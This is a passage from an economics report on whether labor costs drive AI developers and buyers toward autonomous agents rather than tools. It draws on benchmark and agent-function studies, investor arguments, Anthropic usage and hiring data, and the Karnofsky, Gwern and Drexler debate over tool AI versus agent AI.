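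Such bills don't show how much work the agents did, so people can't conclude from them, as some have, that agents cost more than the workers they replace. A team that spends twice its payroll on computing gets a bargain if its agents do five times as much useful work as its people, but wastes its money if they mostly produce code that nobody needs. Neely sensibly suggests that companies track the cost per unit of useful output.

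There are few good public figures for an agent's full cost, especially on long tasks. That cost includes the computing for failed attempts, the time people spend checking and the errors they miss. Exam questions are a poor substitute because a computer can grade the answers, so the results leave out the cost of human checking. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee. At least for that kind of work, checking and correcting even the best models' output still adds a substantial cost.

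### When expensive computing favors tools

Agents usually need more computing than tools because they do work that a person would otherwise do, so expensive computing can make a tool the better choice even where wages are high. At $60 an hour and with the $5,000 penalty, the accountant's agent is cheaper as long as its extra computing costs less than $140 per return, nearly four times the original $38. At $40 an hour, the limit is $60 per return.

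The agent's cost advantage depends on how wages change relative to the price of computing. A 10% raise, from $60 to $66, increases that advantage by $24 per return. The cost of the extra computing would have to rise 63%, from $38 to $62, to cancel this out. Computing is a small part of the total cost in this example, so its price has to change a lot to matter. An agent that ran for days and used $200 of computing per return would be far more sensitive to that price.

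Computing costs especially affect chains of steps, because chains rely on repeated attempts. Suppose each step in the example by Demirer and colleagues costs $2 in computing every time AI tries it. The three-step chain would then use about $23 of computing, or about $21 more than having AI do only the last step. The chain saves 20 minutes of the worker's time. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $20, so the chain costs slightly more overall. At $120 an hour, it is worth $40, so the chain costs much less.

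Expensive computing would therefore make agents uneconomical in low-wage work first. Computing prices also vary much less across countries than wages do, so an agent that pays for itself in Zurich may not in Manila, even if it does the work equally well in both places.

Computing could become more expensive if demand outruns supply. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but the use of agents could grow even faster. More efficient models would partly offset any price increase, since each task would need less computing.

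When computing is expensive, a firm can also save money by having someone check an agent's work halfway through and stop it if it has gone wrong. High wages give the firm a reason to check only once, at the end, or not at all.

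## Are developers building agents for the work that costs most?

If labor costs steer AI development, developers should put the most effort into the work employers spend the most on, provided agents can do it. So far, they have concentrated on programming. Programmers are well paid but earn only a modest share of all wages, and benchmarks and public software for agents cover much less of what managers, engineers and lawyers do.

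In some theories, inventors respond to the wage bill, the total that employers pay for a type of work. An occupation with 100,000 people earning $150,000 a year has a wage bill of $15 billion. One with a million people earning $40,000 has a wage bill of $40 billion, so under these theories it should attract more effort if it is as easy to automate.

### Which jobs do benchmarks cover?

Agent benchmarks are sets of tasks that researchers use to test agents. They also influence what developers train agents to do, so they are a rough guide to where research effort goes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with data on 1,016 American occupations. Because many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, the researchers analyzed a sample of about 10,000. They used a language model to match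 each task to the types of work listed in O*NET, the U.S. government's database of what people do in each occupation. People who checked some of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

The benchmarks overwhelmingly test computing and mathematical work, mainly programming. Wang and colleagues put this field at 7.6% of American employment. Three other fields barely appear, although people do most of their work on computers:

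| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal work | 0.3% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues also estimated each field's wage bill by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by their median salary. Management has a very large wage bill but very few benchmark tasks. The researchers conclude that convenience explains the choice of tasks better than employment or economic value does. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe in writing and to check. They can check a program by running tests, but it may take years to find out whether a manager chose the right strategy.

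The 88% figure probably exaggerates how much of a manager's job an agent could do. A language model had to label every task as either digital or physical, so it may have counted settling a dispute between two employees as digital. Wang and colleagues also found that benchmarks contain very little work that involves dealing with other people, which is a large part of management. Some of the gap may therefore exist because management is hard to automate, which even developers who cared only about wage bills would take into account.

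### What have developers connected agents to?

An agent acts by calling other software, for instance to read a calendar or send a payment. Since late 2024, developers have published a huge number of small programs for agents to call, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside software and data. Developers call these programs "tools", but "agent functions" is a clearer name in this report, which contrasts tools with agents.

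*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere, has the largest count. In May 2026, Cohere's researchers collected 696,291 agent functions from seven public directories and had a language model compare each one with the most similar task in O*NET. A function passed only if it performed the whole task, not if it just gave a worker information or handled a single step. Only 2.6% of the functions passed, or about 18,000, and 419 of 923 occupations had none that passed.

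The 2.6% figure doesn't capture everything agents can do. Most of the work-related functions that failed the test either did part of a task or combined parts of several. An agent with one function that reads invoices and another that sends payments can pay a company's bills, even though neither function passes the test. An agent that can control a web browser can also do office work for which nobody has published a special function. Many of the 419 occupations also probably involve little computer work. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) compiled an earlier, smaller dataset from public sources, in which nearly all the occupations without functions involved little computer work.

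Cohere treats 2.6% as a minimum because companies keep many of their functions private. Counting those functions could only raise the number that perform a whole task, but it would lower the percentage if private functions passed the test less often than public ones. Cohere expects the opposite, since companies probably build many private functions for back-office work that O*NET describes well.

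Developers have built more agent functions for occupations whose work AI could plausibly do. Across the 178 occupations with enough data, Cohere compared the availability of agent functions with scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which rate whether a language model and related software could at least halve the time a task takes. The correlation was fairly strong, at 0.54, but the scores account for only about 29% of the variation between occupations (0.54² is 0.29). Wages and other influences could explain much of the rest.

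Wages could also partly explain the correlation, because *GPTs are GPTs* found that higher-wage occupations were more exposed to AI. Suppose developers build many functions for financial analysts and few for receptionists. They might be choosing the work that AI does best or the work that costs most, and the correlation would look the same either way. A better test, which Cohere did not run, would compare occupations that AI can do about equally well but that have very different wage bills.

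Cohere found that, on average, the functions developers built fell almost exactly in the middle between an occupation's most routine and most specialized tasks. If labor costs were decisive, one might expect functions to concentrate on specialized tasks, which usually take more expertise. Functions were more specialized in computing and healthcare, though the healthcare result rests on only five occupations. In legal work, production and sales, they mostly covered routine tasks. Cohere's explanation is that specialized work is easier to automate when people already do it through software, and harder when it is physical or depends on personal contact. Cost alone is unlikely to explain why lawyers' most expensive work has attracted fewer functions than their routine work.

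### From giving information to taking action

Stein's data covers 177,436 agent functions that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein divides them into functions that find information, functions that analyze it, and functions that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Functions that change something grew from 27% of downloads to 65%. Most of this growth came from general-purpose functions that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

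This is good evidence that developers are equipping AI to act rather than only give advice. It is weaker evidence that they are giving AI more autonomy, because a person may still approve every action. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because developers may install a function to try it and then abandon it, and the count leaves out many ready-made connections in products such as Claude. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are testing.

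Labor costs are unlikely to have caused such a rapid change. Wages usually rise by only a few percent in 16 months, whereas models and the software around them improved enormously. High wages could still have made developers more eager to use those improvements. About half of the downloads for which Stein had locations came from the United States, where labor is expensive. But the United States also has a large software industry, and the location data came from a directory whose users are mostly Western developers.

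Agents are also making agent functions cheaper to build. The share of newly published MCP servers, the packages that contain these functions, that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Lower costs can make it worthwhile to build functions for occupations with small wage bills, so developers may start to cover more occupations even if wages stay the same.

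### Can programmers' pay explain the focus on software?

Software and other computing work accounts for 67% of the functions in Stein's data and 90% of the downloads. Programmers' high pay could explain some of this. If people in computing make up 7.6% of workers and earn twice as much as everyone else on average, they earn about 14% of all wages. But agents can't lay bricks or cut hair, so a fairer comparison counts only wages for work done on computers. If that includes all computing work and a third of everyone else's, computing accounts for about 33% of those wages.

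That would justify a lot of effort on software, but only half of its 67% share of agent functions. Computing workers would have to earn about eight times as much as everyone else for computing to account for 67% of the relevant wages. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but programmers' pay almost certainly isn't the whole explanation.

Developers may also build coding agents because code can automate other jobs. A coding agent can write a program that reconciles an accountant's records or sorts a law firm's contracts, so a better one may save labor in those fields too. Wang and colleagues agree but add that general software benchmarks don't capture the details of work in other fields. An agent may write excellent code for a tax calculation and still apply the wrong tax rule.

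If developers focus on code because it is useful everywhere, they may be responding to wages across the whole economy, and would have good reason to build coding agents even if programmers earned very little. The heavy investment in software therefore can't show that programmers' wages attracted it, though labor costs in general may have.

Developers also build agents for themselves. They know programming well, can test a coding agent on their own work, and notice immediately when it saves them time. Cohere thinks this partly explains why computing has so many functions, and adds that public directories exaggerate the pattern because MCP began in the software industry. Use through Smithery, one of the directories in Stein's study, was somewhat less concentrated, with computing at 80% instead of 90%.

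Benchmarks and public directories miss much of what companies build in private. A bank that connects an agent to its own loan system has no reason to publish the connection, and an AI company may keep its best training tasks secret. A lot of work on finance, law or administration could therefore be missing from the public evidence, which shows what researchers and independent developers choose to work on better than it shows where companies spend most of their money.

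### Workers' wishes

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do it completely, from "not at all" to "entirely". The average rating was above the scale's midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

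The researchers also asked 52 AI experts which tasks agents could do, then looked at which tasks start-ups were working on. They took the start-ups from Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, and had a language model match each company's description to tasks in the survey. They report that 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The average number of start-ups per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted automation, so workers' wishes seem to have made no difference to which tasks start-ups worked on.

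Expert ratings of what AI could do made no clear difference either, which seems to conflict with Cohere's findings. Cohere used the same survey for 65 occupations and found that agent functions followed the experts' ratings but not the workers' wishes. Both results may hold, because a start-up can raise money for a product that doesn't work yet, whereas a published function usually does something already. The start-ups also favored computing, with most matches in software development and business analysis. Research papers on agents likewise concentrated on computer science and engineering.

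The finding that developers ignore workers' wishes doesn't show that labor costs matter. Developers responding to labor costs would probably ignore those wishes, because employers usually decide which products to buy, and an employer may want to automate an expensive task even if the people doing it enjoy it. But developers who just build whatever is easiest would ignore workers' wishes too.

Workers often wanted something between an AI tool and a fully autonomous agent. When Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration each task needed, equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The survey ran from January to May 2025, when agents were much less capable. Workers might now be more willing to hand over some tasks, or more worried about losing their jobs.

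### The agents on sale

Commercial agents cover a wider range of work than benchmarks do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents available at the end of 2025 and rated their autonomy on the five-level scale from operator to observer.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products that can take actions | 12 | 1–3 |
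| Agents that operate a browser or device | 5 | 4–5 |
| Agents for business processes | 13 | 3–5 once running |

Companies advertised 12 of the agents for research and summarizing information, 11 for business processes in departments such as human resources, sales and customer support, and seven for operating websites. Businesses employ many people in those departments, so developers may be pursuing large wage bills, but a simpler possible explanation is that the departments already keep their records in software an agent can use.

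The list leaves out agents that work in only one field, so it can't show how much companies invest in law or programming compared with other fields. It includes Claude Code only because people can also use it for work other than programming. Staufer and colleagues also required every product to reach at least level 2, so the list can't show whether developers put more effort into agents than into tools.

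Many companies build both tools and agents into one product. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is at level 1, but its research feature can work at levels 3 to 5. Business customers can often choose how much autonomy to allow. For example, agents from HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, ask for approval by default, but a customer can let them act automatically when a record changes. A developer that sells such a product doesn't have to choose between agents and tools, and labor costs may affect which settings its customers choose more than they affect what it builds.

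### What do AI companies and investors say about wages?

AI companies and their investors describe wages as potential revenue. In August 2026, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. The company reportedly based this figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what businesses spend on software. One investor told Nolan that the market for an AI product that does a whole job is essentially the labor market for that job.

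The figure is nearly as large as the whole American economy, and critics have ridiculed it. A total addressable market is what a company would earn if it captured every possible sale, so it is not a forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* compares it with the company's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, less than 1% of the total. A huge estimate also helps a company justify a high share price and heavy spending on computing. Because this estimate includes nearly every kind of work, it gives Anthropic no reason to favor one occupation over another, or agents over tools that also save labor.

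Venture capital firms argue for agents more directly. Sequoia Capital's March 2026 essay *Services* distinguishes "copilots", which help a professional, from "autopilots", which sell the finished work. A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant. A developer selling a copilot competes for the software budget, while one selling finished accounts can compete for the accountant's pay.

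*The Agent Economy*, by Felicis, another venture capital firm, puts labor budgets at 35 times software budgets and gives this as one reason to invest in agents. Investors also cite labor shortages. The venture capitalist Tunguz looks for markets with repetitive work, too few workers and pressure on profits. Andreessen Horowitz points out that long training can make workers scarce, whatever they earn. Sequoia reports that the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand has grown, and argues that the shortage is making accounting firms accept AI faster. The end of the bracero program similarly sped up mechanization among American tomato growers.

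Even so, Sequoia Capital considers the type of work as well as the size of its wage bill. It separates work that follows rules, however complicated, from work that needs judgment, and says AI reached programming first because programming mostly follows rules. Management consulting is the largest market on its list, at $300 billion to $400 billion, but Sequoia names no promising company there because most of the work requires judgment. It names three for routine legal work, such as drafting contracts, a market of only $20 billion to $25 billion. Benchmarks that barely cover legal work are therefore a poor guide to commercial interest in it.

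Sequoia also advises start-ups to begin with work that companies already pay outside firms to do. The customer then only has to change suppliers, whereas replacing its own employees would mean reorganizing the business. If start-ups follow this advice, $1 million spent on an outside accounting firm will attract more investment in agents than $1 million spent on in-house accountants.

All these statements come from people who profit if others believe them. Venture capital firms own shares in companies that sell agents, and Sequoia ends its essay by inviting founders to get in touch. The statements are better evidence of how investors justify their decisions than of what causes those decisions. But founders need money, so they have good reason to propose products that investors say they want. Investors' interest in wage budgets could therefore steer development toward agents even if their market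 estimates are far too high.

Tools have also sold well. Sequoia acknowledges that the fastest-growing AI companies in 2025 sold copilots, and expects many of them to try to become autopilots. That could put them in competition with their own customers. Harvey, for example, sells AI to law firms. If it sold finished contracts directly to other companies, it would take work from those firms.

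## Do buyers use AI to replace labor or to assist it?

Buyers use AI both to replace labor and to assist it. They have moved a lot of work to agents since late 2025, and many firms now hire fewer people as a result, though they have dismissed very few. Buyers' choices matter for research because labor costs affect developers mostly through their customers. There is good evidence that demand for agents is growing, but much less evidence that high wages are the cause.

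### How much work do people hand over?

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports in which a model sorts samples of Claude conversations by how the user worked with Claude. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. This includes plain orders ("translate this document") and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. A conversation is collaborative if the user develops a piece of work with Claude, has Claude check something, or tries to learn.

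These categories only roughly match the distinction between agents and tools. Someone who has Claude edit an email, then reads the result and asks for changes, stays in control, so she is using Claude as a tool even though the index counts the conversation as automated.

In chat, the balance between collaboration and automation has changed little. Collaborative conversations made up 57% of the total in January 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Automated conversations overtook them that August. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that people gave Claude a task and let it work on its own in 39% of conversations, up from 27% in late 2024. But by February 2026, the collaborative share had risen back to 53%, according to PPC Land.

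Businesses hand over more work to AI than chat users do. Many connect their own software to Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, so nobody has to type into a chat window. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this API use as automated, compared with about 50% of chat use. Typical API jobs include answering billing questions and drafting sales emails.

The automated share of API use then fell sharply by February 2026, probably because of how the index labels tasks rather than because businesses took work back from AI. Anthropic explains in the March 2026 edition that coding had been moving from chat to the API, largely through Claude Code, which splits one job into many small calls. The index labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land also attributes the drop to a change in how the index classifies work.

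How much people delegate also depends on what developers offer them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they did the same kinds of task. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. People who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code, so the product may not explain the whole gap.

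For other companies' models, the best data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) count the tokens, or pieces of text, that these models process. They call a response agentic if it ends by calling outside software, for example to run code or edit a file. Agentic responses accounted for 8.5% of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

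Token counts overstate how much customers use agents. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks used two-thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of requests, because each request took at least five times as many tokens as other requests. Tokens from non-agentic responses grew almost sixfold over the year, which suggests that customers added agents to their simpler uses of AI instead of switching. The data also don't show whether a person approved each action.

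### Handing over a task without cutting a job

Much of what people use Claude for was never paid work. About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations are personal on weekdays, rising to nearly half on weekends.

A task is usually only part of a job. Suppose a marketing manager spends four hours of a 40-hour week on reports and gives that work to an AI agent. Her employer still needs her for the other 36 hours. If ten managers each save four hours, the firm could get by with nine, but only if it can rearrange the work and has nothing else for the tenth to do. Collaborative use can also eliminate jobs, since an insurer may need fewer claims handlers if a tool helps each of them settle more claims.

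Anthropic is an extreme example of a company that delegates work to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Much of that is presumably work the company would never have hired people to do. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and their attention became the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the work week.

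The agents may still have affected who got hired. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article, reports that entry-level technical hires fell from nearly 30% to 9% after March 2025. Outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

### Do high-wage countries and jobs hand over more?

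Anthropic found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways than people in higher-income countries, even after adjusting for differences in the tasks they bring to it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if labor costs drove demand for agents, because people in high-wage countries should then hand over more of their work.

But people in rich countries use Claude much more, so they may still hand over more work in total. Suppose 1,000 workers in a rich country have 100 conversations a day and hand over a task in 45% of them, while 1,000 workers in a poorer country have 20 and do so in 60%. The workers in the rich country would hand over 45 tasks a day, compared with 12 in the poorer one. Wages could explain some of the difference in use, but so could better internet access, more office jobs and more money for subscriptions.

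The difference in shares has several possible explanations that have nothing to do with wages:

- **Skill.** Someone who knows a subject well can improve Claude's draft, while someone who doesn't may have to take it as it is. Anthropic cites the International Monetary Fund's view that workers in poorer countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that let AI complement their work.
- **Income.** People who can't afford a subscription have tighter usage limits, so they may ask for a finished answer instead of going back and forth.
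- **Type of use.** The adjustment for tasks is fairly coarse. A student's essay and a consultant's report might count as similar writing tasks, though the consultant has more reason to revise.
- **Experience.** People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to give it plain orders. Where Claude caught on earlier, more users have that experience.

The country comparison also covers chat but leaves out the API, through which companies hand over the largest share of their work. In chat, the person typing usually decides how to use Claude, and an employee has less reason than her employer to save labor because she doesn't pay her own wages. The result is therefore weak evidence against the labor-cost argument.

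The comparison between occupations is harder to interpret. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupations that normally do that work. Conversations in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI helping workers than displacing them, since people stay involved in the most valuable work.

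But by the same numbers, users in high-wage work stepped in about 25% less often for a given amount of output (1 ÷ 1.34 is about 0.75). They may have taken more turns because their tasks were bigger. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code, where well-paid programmers delegate a lot. In a separate study, Anthropic measured how exposed occupations are to AI, giving automated use extra weight, and found that workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be higher-paid. That fits the labor-cost argument better, although it could also be because well-paid people do more of their work on computers.

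Customers seem willing to pay for better AI when the work is expensive. For each additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points in the API. Higher-wage tasks are often harder, so this may reflect difficulty as much as wages. Better models also improve both tools and agents, so paying for them doesn't imply a preference for agents.

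### Did firms exposed to agents advertise fewer jobs?

Borri and colleagues looked for an effect on hiring across the American economy. They had 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed companies, but no data on which of those companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For each company, they estimated this equation over 26 weeks:

share return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + b × market return + error

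The researchers measured returns relative to a safe investment. They call β the agentic beta. A high value means a company's shares tended to do well in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, after allowing for the market as a whole. The researchers then checked whether companies with high betas later advertised fewer jobs.

A company with a beta one standard deviation above the average had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. If betas follow a bell curve, such a beta is higher than that of about 84% of companies.

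A company that is about to shrink might have both an unusual share price and fewer vacancies, so Borri and colleagues also studied a single event, Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025, which greatly improved what agents could do. They used each company's beta from three days before the release. Until then, growth in job postings had not differed significantly between companies with high and low betas. Over the six months after the release, growth was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of exposure.

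The effect was limited to some kinds of jobs. These estimates also account for each company's exposure to AI use in general, which brings the overall figure down to 4.15%:

| Type of job posting | Difference in growth over six months | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | −0.39% | No |
| Non-senior | −4.54% | Yes |
| Requires 6 or more years of experience | +1.49% | No |
| Requires 0–5 years of experience | −4.87% | Yes |
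| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.17% | No |
| All other postings | −5.23% | Yes |

Exposure to AI use in general had no significant link with job postings once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents. This suggests that agents affect hiring differently from AI as a whole. Demand held up for people who work with AI tools, but only 2.3% of postings are for such workers, and the difference in demand between them and other workers is marginally significant.

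If agents caused the decline, they replaced less experienced workers first, even though senior workers cost more. That fits the idea that senior staff direct and check the agents.

### What a share price can reveal about agents

A high beta doesn't show that a company uses agents. Investors might buy its shares because they expect it to save on labor, because it sells something that AI companies need, or for an unrelated reason that coincided with growth in agent use. Each beta is estimated from at most 26 weekly returns, and weekly growth in agentic tokens is very erratic.

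Borri and colleagues checked the exposure measure against whether companies mentioned AI agents in their filings over the next six months. Companies did so 5.5% of the time, and those with exposure one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to. The measure therefore contains some information about agents, but companies can mention agents without using them much.

The pattern across jobs fits less well with agents replacing workers. After the release, postings fell by an estimated 2.80% for production, transportation and material-moving jobs, slightly more than the 2.27% for management, business, science and arts jobs. AI agents in 2025 could do very little of the first group's work. The effect was close to zero in high technology and telecom, where one would expect companies to adopt agents early. Standard measures of how much of an occupation's work AI can do didn't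 consistently predict where postings fell either.

The betas may partly reflect something else that moved share prices in 2025. The 26 weeks before the release include April and May, when agent use was rising fast and news about American tariffs caused large swings in the stock market. Companies sensitive to tariffs could therefore have had high betas by coincidence. The lack of any earlier difference in job postings counts against this, since tariffs would probably have affected hiring before October.

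Borri and colleagues also found no decline in advertised pay. But they averaged pay across all of a company's postings, so fewer junior postings would raise the average even if pay for each job stayed the same. The study measures how agents affect labor demand. It doesn't test whether companies with higher labor costs were more exposed to agents, so even if its main result is right, it isn't evidence that labor costs affect demand for agents.

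### Why do firms buy AI?

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. In most cases, the company planned to expand with its existing workforce, while about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it had an agent check documents against its approval rules.

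Most companies seemed to want AI to increase their output. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). These figures probably understate the role of labor costs, because a company that grows without hiring also saves on wages. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI.

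Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users for the June edition of its index, and 86% said AI made them faster, 82% said it let them do a wider range of work, and 69% said it improved quality. Only 27% said it saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought.

None of this evidence comes from a representative survey of employers. Anthropic interviewed its own customers and chose them for variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). Managers may also prefer to tell their AI supplier about growth rather than job cuts, and few would admit that they want AI to weaken their workers' bargaining power.

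Nine of the companies did reduce their spending on outsourced software development, customer service or legal work, and Faisal reports that offshore contractors were affected first. A company can change suppliers more easily than it can replace its own employees, as Sequoia Capital notes in its advice to start-ups. On a simple version of the labor-cost argument, companies would replace offshore workers last, because they usually cost less per hour than American employees.

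## Would developers build agents even if labor were cheap?

Developers would probably build agents even if labor were cheap, although fewer businesses would buy them. Other explanations for building agents don't depend on what customers pay their workers. Training a model to carry out tasks also makes it better at answering questions, and researchers find it easier to test AI alone than with a human partner. OpenAI also set out to build autonomous systems before it had much to sell.

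### Could a tool do everything an agent can?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people who worried about dangerous AI had neglected the possibility of building tools. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

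In Karnofsky's terms, an agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows a person the result. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, so he thought even a very advanced AI could work as a tool.

If Karnofsky is right, labor costs should matter a great deal. The tool's plan would be as good as the agent's, so the agent would save only the time someone spends reading the plan and carrying it out. Where that time costs almost nothing, a buyer has little reason to want an agent and might prefer the tool because it is safer.

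In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern argued that tools would be both slower and less intelligent than agents. The speed argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a stock trade takes, even an infinitely fast program can only make the trade twice as fast.

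Cheap labor could remove the need for agents in some work, but not all of it. An insurer with too many claims to review may not need an agent if it can hire more reviewers cheaply. But a trading firm can't make a single trade faster by hiring more traders.

People can also make the result worse, in which case they aren't worth including even if their labor is free. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. Gwern reports that human players contributed a lot at first, but by about 2007 their mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

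### Does acting make a model better at answering?

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to do. These choices include ones a user would never notice, such as which part of a photo to examine, how long to work on a problem, and which examples to learn from.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a chemical breaks down. If it learns from experiments at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 100 of them to find the answer to within a degree. If it can choose the temperatures, it tries 50 degrees first, then 25 or 75, and needs only seven experiments, because each result halves the remaining range. On simple problems like this, choosing the experiments reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

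AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is Gwern's most famous example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games. Then it played against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games and raised its play from professional to superhuman level.

Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since the agent can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and an agent that deletes the wrong files hasn't learned this.

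Current training methods support much of Gwern's argument, but not all of it. A base model learns by predicting text people have already written, without choosing anything. Gwern expected systems that learn only from fixed data to fall behind, yet this stage gives models most of their broad knowledge.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a difficult math competition from 15.6% to 71%. Although the model was only answering questions, it learned to try different approaches and go back over its mistakes.

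Developers now use the same method for longer tasks, in which a model searches the web, runs code and edits files before a computer checks the outcome. This also makes the model a better adviser. For example, a lawyer who asks whether a precedent still stands will get a better answer from a model that has learned to look it up.

Developers who train models to act don't have to sell them as agents. A Go program that learned by playing itself can also suggest moves to a human player. Gwern's argument about intelligence explains why developers would train models this way whatever labor costs, but not why customers would let the models act unsupervised. Still, turning a model trained this way into an agent takes relatively little extra work, so labor would have to be very cheap before developers stopped doing it.

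Labor costs can also affect training. A model can practice working alone on tasks that a computer checks, but to practice helping people it needs people, or a good simulation of them. A million practice sessions with a person, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours of human time, which would cost $5 million at $30 an hour and $500,000 at $3. Cheap labor would therefore make good tools more affordable to train, though people would still be much slower than an automatic check.

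### Drexler's alternative to general agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines an AI service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. For example, a translation system may need a huge amount of knowledge about the world, but it uses that knowledge to translate a text and then stops. Drexler thought that enough services, including one that develops new services, could provide everything people might want from a general agent. He saw little practical reason to build an AI that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals, though he expected curiosity and "long-standing aspirations" to lead people to build one anyway.

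The services in Drexler's report include agents with limited tasks, and he expected AI to automate human work gradually and perhaps thoroughly. Gwern's description of the report as an argument that narrow tools will win out economically is thus a little misleading. A service that settles insurance claims by itself replaces claims handlers, so high wages would make it more valuable. Drexler's view is compatible with the labor-cost argument, but it implies that employers could save all that labor without anyone building a general agent.

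Drexler also gives a good reason to limit Gwern's argument about speed. He agrees that competition can push people to let AI make quick tactical decisions in markets or on a battlefield. But strategic decisions are less urgent, the stakes are higher, and people can evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. For example, a company gains little by deciding in a second whether to buy a rival.

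Drexler's forecast has been only partly right. He doubted that training one system on many very different tasks would have a compelling advantage, and expected reinforcement learning to produce specialized components. Instead, developers train one model for programming, law and much else. But people mostly use these models as he described, by giving an agent a limited task and having it stop when the task is done.

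### Which came first, the ambition or the market?

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered the new charter in April 2018. Later that month, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described OpenAI to Congress in submitted testimony as a non-profit and gave as an example of its work a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2 (Clark, 2018).

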